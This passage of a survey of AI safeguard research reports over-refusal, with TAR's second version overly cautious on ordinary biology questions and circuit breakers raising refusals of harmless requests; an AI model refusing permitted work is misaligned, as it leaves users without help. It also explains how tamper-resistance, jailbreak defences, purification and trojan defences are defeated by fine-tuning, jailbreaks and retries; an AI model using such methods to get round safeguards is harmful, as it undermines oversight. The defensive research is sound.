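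They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Suppose there are only four possible words. A model that gives each of them 25% has an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible, and the same cross-entropy. A model that gives the correct word 0.1% and each of the others 33.3% has a higher cross-entropy, 6.9, but a lower entropy, 1.1. The cross-entropy defence favours the second model, although that model must in some sense still encode which word is correct in order to avoid it. The entropy defence favours the first model, because its probabilities give no sign of which word is correct.

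With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of its 64 steps. The effect also held in one test of 1,000 steps, where the attacker's loss never fell below 7. By comparison, an attacker fine-tuning a model protected by LLMU, an earlier method, succeeded in under 20 steps.

The researchers compared simulated attacks with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase kept the attacker's loss high for longer. Designers can therefore increase resistance by using more computation, but an attacker can also run more steps.

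### Results against other fine-tuning attacks

The researchers tested TAR with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. Each attack ran for 500 steps, and the attacks differed in text, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and other settings. The table gives average accuracies. Of the four earlier or simpler methods, LLMU performed best after the attacks.

| Subject | WMDP, no safeguard | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | WMDP, LLMU after attacks | MMLU, no safeguard | MMLU, TAR |
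|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than the other methods, but it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 points. In the biosecurity experiment, reducing λ from 4 to 1 recovered most of the lost ability, raising MMLU from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised the biosecurity score after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

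It is less clear how much of this counts as protection against unseen attacks. Twenty of the 26 biosecurity attacks fine-tuned the model on the same collection of biology passages as two of the simulated attackers, and only two of the 26 used hazardous text that was new to the model. The researchers had also added some of the test attacks because those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. This made the test harder, but it also means the researchers improved the method in response to attacks in the test.

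One experiment left an attack out of training. Two of the 26 test attacks combine harmless and hazardous text. These two attacks brought the biosecurity score back to 58.7% when the simulated attackers did not include this combination, compared with only 29.7% when they did. TAR gave little protection against the omitted attack even though it used the same biology passages and learning rates as other simulated attackers.

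Including the combination also helped against other attacks. The average score over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Excluding the two combined attacks, the average fell by about 8 percentage points. Adding an attack to the list can therefore improve protection against others, though omitting one can leave a serious gap.

None of the simulated attackers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that trains a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. TAR resisted LoRA attacks inconsistently, which the averages in the table hide.

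Protection transferred even less between tampering and jailbreaks. Tamirisa and colleagues trained another version of TAR to keep refusing harmful requests. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. But before any tampering, it was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model, with a success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7%. The model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG was vulnerable to fine-tuning, which raised the jailbreak success rate from 25.0% to 78.3%.

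### Small changes to the test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the published TAR model for biosecurity. They also tested RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to turn its activations for harmful questions into noise. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were claimed to resist.

Repeating an attack was sometimes enough to defeat the defence. Researchers ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, shuffling the fine-tuning text differently every time. The original results were within the range of these runs, but for all three attacks the best run scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model. An attacker can keep the best run and throw away the others. RepNoise had a similar problem, because its original tests had been run without shuffling the data.

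Tamirisa and colleagues later found a fault in their tests. The data-loading software had ignored their random seeds, so the model had already seen every ordering of the text used in the tests. The first version of their paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. After correcting the fault, they found that resistance held across different orderings for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but varied at 1,000 steps. The figures in the table above come from the corrected tests.

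This partly reconciles the two sets of results, since Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps. But a defence that holds for 500 steps and often fails by 1,000 only doubles the number of steps an attacker needs.

Attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a standard software package, or changed how the learning rate varied during the attack. They think TAR works partly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the first gradients were extremely large, and the resulting updates may have damaged the model so badly that it could not learn. When they avoided this instability, the attack largely restored the biosecurity score.

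Two results from the original experiments fit this explanation. Tamirisa and colleagues observed that when a model's hazardous-knowledge score stayed low after an attack, its general ability was low too. They also trained a version of TAR without the initial safeguard, and its biosecurity score fell from 47.3% to 35.5% after fine-tuning attacks meant to restore that knowledge.

If TAR mainly makes fine-tuning fail, the knowledge could still be in the model. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless text alone, which should not have taught the model anything hazardous, largely restored the biosecurity score. With RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour. Not all harmless fine-tuning has this effect. Tamirisa and colleagues found that fine-tuning on economics raised TAR's biosecurity score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

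The first published TAR model could reveal hazardous knowledge without fine-tuning. It scored about 25% in the standard test format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and graded the written answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous material in training text that was meant to be harmless, and released a second version without the weakness. Qi and colleagues found that version overly cautious about ordinary biology questions.

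TAR did make some fine-tuning attacks less reliable, but these experiments show that an unseen attack can differ from a seen one in nothing but the order of its training examples. An average over 26 similar attacks is weak evidence of what an attacker can achieve by trying different settings and keeping the best result.

### A broader search for attacks

TamperBench comes closer to how such an attacker would work, because it searches for the best settings for each attack on each model. Hossain and colleagues found that the worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower for the published TAR model than for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 0.88. But even before any tampering, TAR scored only 0.18 on the benchmark's test of knowledge and reasoning, against about 0.45 for the ordinary model. TAR lost some of those points by not following the required answer format and the rest by giving wrong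 answers.

A form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to comply with requests written as jailbreaks, produced the highest harmfulness score on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, with an average score of 0.82 compared with 0.84, so attackers lose little if a defence blocks only the most damaging attack.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences, including their own implementation of TAR, to three models each. None withstood all the attacks while preserving the models' ability. TAR reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 but left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

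Some defences did better against the weaker attackers they were designed for. The researchers tuned two defences against an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the fine-tuning data. One of them, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, every model tested scored 0.82 or higher with either defence. As with image classifiers, robustness to a weak attack did not carry over to a much stronger version.

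This comparison puts TAR at some disadvantage, because TamperBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests, while TAR's best results concern hazardous knowledge. TamperBench also did not test defences that try to prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge, for example by filtering its training data. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that training against a few fine-tuning attacks will stop someone who can search for others.

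### Learning the attacker during training

TAR trains a model against simulated attackers drawn from a list that people wrote. AntiDote, another method for resisting tampering, instead trains a second network to act as the attacker. This network learns to produce harmful changes to the model's weights, while the model learns to keep its safeguards despite them. When training removes one weakness, the attacker can search for another, so the designers would not need to know beforehand that, say, a combination of harmless and hazardous text gets past the defence.

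They still have to choose the attack set, which here means the kinds of weight change the attacker can make. A learned attacker may also search that set badly, as one-step gradient attacks do on images. The best check would be a test by independent attackers who can choose their own settings. Hossain and colleagues ran such a test but did not include AntiDote.

### Leaving out families of jailbreaks

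*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on jailbreak attacks left out of training. The defence leaves a model's weights unchanged and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. It learns which 20% of the heads to adjust, and how much to strengthen or weaken each one depending on the prompt. The threat model is an attacker who can send prompts but cannot change the model.

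Training used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. In the main experiment, the harmful ones came equally from plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and GCG attacks. The test used 235 prompts from each of nine attack types, six of which had played no part in training. The researchers then trained separate versions on only one type of harmful prompt. These are the averages over five language models:

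| Harmful prompts in training | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | 96.58% | 97.68% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.18% | 97.96% |

Without the defence, the models rejected about 71% of the harmful prompts. Training on plain requests alone, with no jailbreaks, raised this to 96.44%, almost the same as training on all three types. This suggests that the defence learned something about harmful requests in general rather than about particular disguises, a kind of transfer that TAR lacked.

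However, the version trained on plain requests still relied indirectly on attack examples. Obidov and colleagues used the same settings, such as the learning rate, for all the versions, and chose them using a validation set that included human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. The effect was probably small, but a strict test would have excluded those examples from tuning too.

The average rejection rate understates the risk from an attacker who tries every method on each request. The version trained on plain requests let through about 3.6% of prompts on average, and 6.2% for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's answers. An attacker who tried all nine attacks could succeed on anywhere from about 6% to 32% of requests, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same ones.

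A more serious problem is that the test was static, meaning it used a fixed set of prompts. The undefended models' GCG and PAIR results match those from a separate experiment that aimed the attacks directly at each model, which suggests that the static prompts were built to fool the undefended models. A GCG string is fitted closely to one model's behaviour, so a defence can make it fail just by changing that behaviour. Another string may work just as well on the defended model, but a static test cannot reveal it.

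Obidov and colleagues ran the necessary comparison for the version trained on plain requests. They repeated the GCG and PAIR searches against the defended models, with these average rejection rates:

| Attack | No defence | Defence, static test | Defence, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 81.5% |

The defence still helped considerably, but PAIR's success rate rose from about 6% to 18%. On one model, DeepSeek-7B, new GCG searches succeeded on 29% of requests, up from 7% in the static test. These rates are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, because they come from two automated methods with limited searches, and an adaptive attacker could design a method for this defence.

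## What makes a safeguard attack-agnostic

A defence that learns from simulated attacks has the same gaps as the simulation. Designers can instead try to build an attack-agnostic safeguard, which uses no examples or knowledge of particular attack procedures. *Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound* (Chhabra, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) uses the term this way. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) uses it more loosely, for a detector that learns from several diverse types of attack.

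Even under the strict definition, a safeguard has to rely on an assumption instead of knowledge of attacks, usually one about what people notice or what normal inputs look like. Attackers can look for cases where that assumption is false.

### Signature and anomaly detection

Computer security has long faced a similar choice. Intrusion detection systems watch a network or computer for break-ins. A signature-based system compares activity with patterns from known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes from a particular malicious program. It raises few false alarms, but it misses a new attack until someone analyses it and adds its signature.

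An anomaly-based system uses a statistical description of normal activity, such as when employees log in and how much data they transfer, and raises an alarm when activity departs from it. This can catch an attack nobody has seen before, but only if the attack looks unusual, so the system may miss an intruder who copies files slowly enough to look like an ordinary employee.

Ordinary users also do unusual things, so false alarms are a problem. Suppose one event in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of normal events. Out of 100,000 events, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

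Adversarial training is closer to signature detection because it starts from known attacks, although a trained network can also resist attacks that differ from its training examples.

### Hard cases

Training with projected gradient descent (PGD) is not attack-agnostic under the strict definition, because the network learns from changes that one procedure finds. But if designers replaced PGD with an equally thorough search of the same ℓ∞ set, they would expect a similar network, whereas searching an ℓ1 set could produce a very different one. PGD training therefore depends mainly on the attack set, and it relies on attackers staying inside that set.

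A safeguard can also work without simulating attacks and still depend on a defined set of attacks. Randomised smoothing, for example, combines a classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an input, but its guarantee covers only changes up to a stated size.

Moayeri and Feizi's detector is harder to classify as attack-agnostic. It uses SimCLR, a network trained on unlabelled photographs to give similar descriptions to different versions of the same picture. SimCLR describes each picture with 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier learns to use them to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. With only five training examples of each of eight attacks, the detector correctly classified 68.5% of ImageNet pictures. Moayeri and Feizi report that such detectors generalise well to attacks left out of training. But the detector still depends on its training examples, and it relies on new attacks leaving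 traces similar to those of known ones. When the researchers designed an attack to evade the detector, they had to add adversarial training, which raised its robustness to that attack to 71.7%.

An anomaly detector that learns only from clean pictures meets the definition. It relies on harmful inputs looking unusual in the features it measures and harmless ones looking normal. Designers still have to choose how unusual an input must be to trigger an alarm. If they choose the threshold that works best on a collection of known attacks, they partly fit the detector to those attacks.

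Dai and colleagues describe two general approaches to attacks that designers cannot foresee. One approximates the set of all changes that people wouldn't notice. The other is regularisation, such as the variation penalty described earlier, which still starts from a known set of attacks and assumes that features that vary less under those attacks will also vary less under others.

### A bound on visible change

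Chhabra and colleagues estimate how much each training picture can change before it starts to look like something else. For each picture, they find the nearest picture with a different label, measured by ℓ1 distance. They assume that halfway between the two, the other picture begins to dominate the appearance. The visual imperceptible bound is

σ ≤ d / (2k)

where d is the distance to the other picture and k makes the bound more cautious. If the nearest picture with another label is 40 units away, the halfway point is at 20, and k = 2 gives a bound of 10.

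Chhabra and colleagues start with a network trained on clean pictures. They then train a copy to give the same answers when random noise, scaled to this bound, alters the pictures. They report better robustness to several attacks, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

The method uses no attack procedure, but it relies on two questionable assumptions. The first is that pixel distance reflects how different two pictures look, which it does poorly when a picture is shifted. The second is that random noise prepares the network for changes an attacker has chosen carefully, which it failed to do in early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues.

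### Perceptual adversarial training

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) kept the search for harmful changes but replaced pixel distance with a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), assumes that attackers will make changes people don't notice and that the measure can detect such changes.

The measure is called LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It compares activations, the numbers that a neural network computes in its inner layers. At each location in a layer, the network produces several activations that respond to different patterns, such as edges or textures. Calculating the distance between two pictures takes four steps:

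1. Run both pictures through an image classifier and record the activations in each layer.
2. At each location, divide the activations by their ℓ2 length, so that only their proportions matter.
3. Divide each layer's results by the square root of its number of locations, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the results into one long list φ(x) for each picture and take the ℓ2 distance between the lists:

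d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

For example, activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) at the same location both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero. Activations of (4, 3) become (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away from the other two.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the measure by showing people an original picture and an attacked one for a second each and asking whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven attacks at three strengths. When they calculated LPIPS with AlexNet, an older image classifier, its correlation with the share of people who noticed a difference was 0.94. That is high, but it is a correlation between averages for each attack and strength, and an attacker can look for individual pictures where the measure is wrong.

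The strongest attack in the paper, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, searches for an altered picture x̃ that maximises

L(x̃, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

L is the network's highest score for a wrong answer minus its score for the right one. The penalty is zero while the altered picture stays within the limit ε, and grows with the distance beyond it. The full attack adjusts λ to find a harmful picture within the limit. Training uses a faster version that doesn't adjust λ in this way, and its pictures may slightly exceed the limit. The network then learns from the altered pictures as in ordinary adversarial training.

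The researchers tried two versions of the defence. In one, the network being trained also supplies the activations for LPIPS, so the measure changes during training. In the other, a fixed AlexNet supplies them. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. "Union" covers the four attacks to its left, none of which was used in the perceptual training.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | Union | Perceptual attack |
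|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four, maximum loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

PAT with AlexNet resisted the four attacks together better than training on all four did, and took about a quarter as long. On spatial attacks, it also beat the network trained only against them, which reached 53.9%. But it was 12 to 15 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the networks in the first three rows, and it did much worse on ℓ∞ attacks than the network trained only against those. On 100 classes from ImageNet, the best PAT network reached 32.5% accuracy against the union of five attacks,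 compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training.

These unseen attacks were close to what the training covered. LPIPS assigned similar distances to all of them, and nearly every ImageNet picture vulnerable to an ℓ2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. PAT therefore seems to transfer well because its attack set includes many of the changes the other attacks make. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the set excludes visible changes such as patches.

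The most worrying results are in the last column of the table, where a thorough search using the perceptual measure reduced accuracy to at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet. Defining a broad set of attacks is much easier than training a network to withstand all of them.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to clean each picture before classifying it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a widely studied version called DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. The model learns only from ordinary pictures. DiffPure has three steps:

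1. Add random noise to the incoming picture.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise gradually.
3. Pass the resulting picture to an ordinary classifier.

The first step calculates

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where x is the incoming picture and t*, the timestep, sets the amount of noise. As t* rises from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 towards 0. With a common noise schedule, t* = 0.1 multiplies the picture by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale is about 0.06 on this one, so the noise is typically about five times as large as the attacker's largest change to a pixel value.

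DiffPure relies on noise drowning out an attack before it destroys the picture's content, and on the diffusion model then restoring something the classifier reads correctly. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked pictures more different. They also prove that the distance between a purified picture and its clean original is at most the size of the attack plus terms that grow with the amount of noise. Because this limit is larger than the attack itself, the theory doesn't guarantee that purification brings a picture closer to the original.

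DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8 was 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. In a separate comparison with PAT, DiffPure scored 70.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.9% under ℓ2 attacks and 55.0% under spatial attacks, while the PAT network that used its own activations scored 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4%. Nie and colleagues noted that purification is slow and that the method cannot handle changes to colour.

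The choice of timestep may also rely on some knowledge of attacks. Nie and colleagues found that the best value depended on the attack, and they used 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.125 for the comparison with PAT. A defender who doesn't know the attack in advance won't know which value is best. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that designers generally can't tune such settings properly without adversarial examples.

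### Stronger tests of purification

A gradient-based attack on DiffPure must trace how a change in the picture affects every denoising step, and storing all those steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately a computer solves that equation. Lee and Kim instead calculated gradients through a similar process with fewer denoising steps, which made the attack much more effective. *ADBM* (2024) used gradients through the full process, recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

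Another problem is that DiffPure adds new noise each time, so the same attacked picture may fool the classifier on one attempt and fail on the next. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing only one attempt understates the risk from attackers who can resubmit a picture. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on an attacked picture, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 11% chance of being right ten times in a row.

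Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024, revised 2026) corrected several faults in earlier gradient calculations. In their strictest test, the attack succeeds if any of ten purified copies fools the classifier at any step of the search. They also tested a defence that classifies several purified copies and takes a majority vote. In the example above, the classifier would label at least six of ten copies correctly 97% of the time, so voting can make the randomness help the defender.

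In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) removed the randomness by using the same noise during the attack and the test. The table compares the results for DiffPure-style defences on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8.

| Source | Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Gradients through fewer denoising steps | 46.8% |
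| *ADBM* | Full gradients | 45.8% |
| Liu and Wei | Same noise in attack and test | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of ten copies may fail | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority vote of ten copies | 39.5% |

The tests used different classifiers and samples of pictures, so small differences mean little. The larger differences reflect what each test allowed the attacker to do. About 46% is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who gets one attempt, and 17% for one who can retry. Liu and Wei assume an attacker who knows the noise in advance, which is unrealistic but helps separate the effects of purification and unpredictability. Retrying the same picture doesn't help against PAT, because its network always gives that picture the same answer.

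These tests need so much computation that inflated results are more likely. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a limited test of a weaker diffusion defence took two Nvidia A100 processors two days, with each processor testing 16 pictures per day. Worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. Researchers with less computing power may have to stop an attack before it succeeds or test very few pictures.

### What purification does to a picture

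Liu and Wei found that purification moves attacked pictures further from their clean originals, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from about 1.1 to about 3.6. Most of this movement comes from the random noise, which affects the result far more than the attack does. An attacker can average gradients over many random draws, but the direction of the resulting attack correlates only weakly (0.17) with that of the best attack for any particular draw.

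Purification offers some protection even without randomness. With the noise held fixed, it shrank the differences between slightly altered versions of a picture to about a quarter of their original size. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.2 can shift the score of the linear classifier with weights 1 and 4 by 1.0, and the same shrinkage would reduce that shift to 0.25. In Liu and Wei's experiments, more noise produced more shrinkage and better robustness, but it also removes more of the picture's content.

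Other studies agree that purification doesn't simply undo an attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the protection to randomness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purification usually smooths or redirects the attacker's changes and rarely restores the original response.

DiffPure assumes that noise will destroy an attack before it destroys the image's content. But noise hides changes to individual pixels better than gradual changes across a whole region, which survive it much as the content does. Kassis and colleagues made such gradual changes by using learned filters to alter neighbouring pixels together, with an LPIPS limit instead of a pixel limit. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and to zero on ImageNet.

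*TARO* (2026) confirms that this kind of attack reduces a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy, and reports 90.1% for its own new purifier. The designers of an earlier purifier, MimicDiffusion, reported a similarly high 92.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, but Kassis and colleagues found that the original tests had failed to calculate meaningful gradients. With corrected gradients and repeated attempts, they measured 2.7%. Independent attackers need to scrutinize TARO's result in a similar way before anyone relies on it.

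## Attack-agnostic safeguards for language models

Developers of language models usually know what they don't want a model to produce, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. They can therefore build a safeguard that targets that output, or the internal activity leading up to it, without having to describe the prompts that might cause it. Designers of image defences, by contrast, have to decide which changes leave a picture looking the same.

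Researchers have tried attack-agnostic safeguards inside the model, at its output, in its training data and in the software that carries out its actions. In principle, these safeguards do not need a list of attacks, but most need a list of harms, which can also have gaps.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for harmful changes to a model's internal activations instead of to its input. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that activations represent the input in a more compressed and abstract form as it passes through the network. Prompts that look nothing alike, such as a request and its translation, may therefore produce similar activations. If so, a model that behaves well throughout a region of activations will withstand every prompt that produces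 activations in that region, including prompts nobody has written yet.

To set this up, one cuts the network in two. The first part, f, turns the input into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an answer. The objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This objective is the same as that of Mądry and colleagues, except that δ is added in the middle of the network. The search for δ again uses projected gradient descent.

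Latent adversarial training (LAT) still has an attack set, which is a region around each set of activations. That region may leave out states that a real jailbreak produces. It also includes states that no input can produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because the extra states may cover failures that developers missed.

Casper and colleagues first tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on image classifiers, using 18 attacks from the benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues that were not used in training. LAT gave the best available robustness at every level of accuracy on unaltered images. On a measure that combines accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, it improved the network 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On a text classifier, the advantage was only 1.1%. The researchers chose which layer to attack by looking for high accuracy on both unaltered and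 attacked inputs, so results under attack influenced at least one setting.

The researchers had given their models trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In some configurations, LAT backfired and made a language model more responsive to its trigger.

#### Aiming at a particular harm

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the search to changes in the model's activations that make a particular harmful answer more likely. Each training example contains a harmful request, the harmful answer and a refusal, and the model learns to refuse despite the change. The designer has to supply examples of the harm but doesn't need to supply any jailbreaks.

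These are the success rates of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
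| AutoPrompt, a gradient search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, though it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. The results in the last column also reflect training against changes to the embeddings, the numbers into which a model first converts each token. The Llama-3 experiment does not separate the effect of this training from that of LAT. The model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

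LAT also needs far less compute than searching through text. On Llama-2, the combined method took about 9 times as many passes through the network as refusal training, while the method Mazeika and colleagues used to train against GCG took about 6,600 times as many. The gap was smaller in processor-hours, with the GCG-based method using about 36 times as many as the combined method.

The best evidence that LAT covers unseen attacks comes from trojans. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove trojans from five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret trigger. They used a standard method that trains a model to prefer harmless answers, with general examples of harmful text and no knowledge of the triggers. This method mostly failed on its own, but adding LAT removed the behaviour from all five models. For one trigger, a score in which higher numbers mean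 more harmless answers rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with the standard method alone and to 2.7 with LAT added.

It is unclear why this worked when the earlier experiments sometimes made trojans worse. Part of the reason may be that the search targeted a particular harm, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT did much worse against some jailbreaks.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) does less to stop an attacker who changes the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues used several methods to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then fine-tuned each model 20 times on the same two examples. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost test performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. An attacker could easily find two examples. They also found jailbreaks for their Llama-3 model by hand, and report that results depend heavily on the training data, the choice of layers and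 the size of the allowed change. They tested no model with more than 10 billion parameters.

### Circuit breakers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) teaches a model to give a good answer even when its activations have shifted towards a bad one. Circuit breakers are meant to stop the model from producing a coherent bad answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write harmful text, whatever the prompt. If training scrambles those states, the model should produce nonsense or a refusal instead.

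Their method, representation rerouting, uses two collections of text. One contains harmful requests and answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations that the model should go on handling normally. Training compares the activations of the new model with those of an untouched copy, and minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

rerouting loss, on harmful text = max(0, cosine of the angle between old and new activations)

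retain loss, on ordinary text = ‖old activations − new activations‖

Suppose harmful text originally produces activations of (3, 4). If the new model produces (6, 8), the direction is the same, so the cosine is 1 and the rerouting loss is at its highest. If it produces (4, −3), the directions are at right angles, the loss is zero, and training does not push them further apart. The weight on the rerouting loss starts high and falls during training, while the weight on the retain loss rises from zero. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one processor.

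#### Whether the training used attacks

Zou and colleagues call the approach attack-agnostic, which is nearly right for the training text. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful requests and answers, and the collection contained no jailbreak prompts. The researchers also removed any example that closely resembled a request in HarmBench, the test suite they used.

Two details complicate the claim that the method is attack-agnostic. Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests, so training on such requests would mostly have altered its refusals. The researchers therefore deleted some requests and kept only the harmful answers, to train on what happens after refusal fails. A harmful answer with no refusal before it looks much like the result of a prefilling attack, so prefilling was not entirely new to the model. They also chose settings such as the strength of the rerouting loss by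 testing on a fixed set of HarmBench attacks. Under the strict definition, this tuning means the method is not attack-agnostic, although it depends on known attacks much less than adversarial training does.

#### Results and limits

The table gives attack success rates for three versions of Mistral-7B. The middle column shows results for the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. That model started from a different version of Mistral, so the comparison isn't exact.

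| Attack | Original model | Trained against GCG | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| AutoDAN, an automated prompt search | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP, with prompts found on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

Compared with the model using circuit breakers, the model trained against GCG did slightly better against GCG and much worse against nearly everything else, as the experiments on image classifiers would suggest. On Llama-3, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. In a model that could call software tools, they cut compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14% when the attacker forced the model to begin the tool call.

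Ordinary performance hardly changed. On a ten-point conversation test, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53, while the model trained against GCG scored 6.00. But the models refused harmless requests more often. On 500 such requests from real users, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and Llama-3's from 2.2% to 6.2%.

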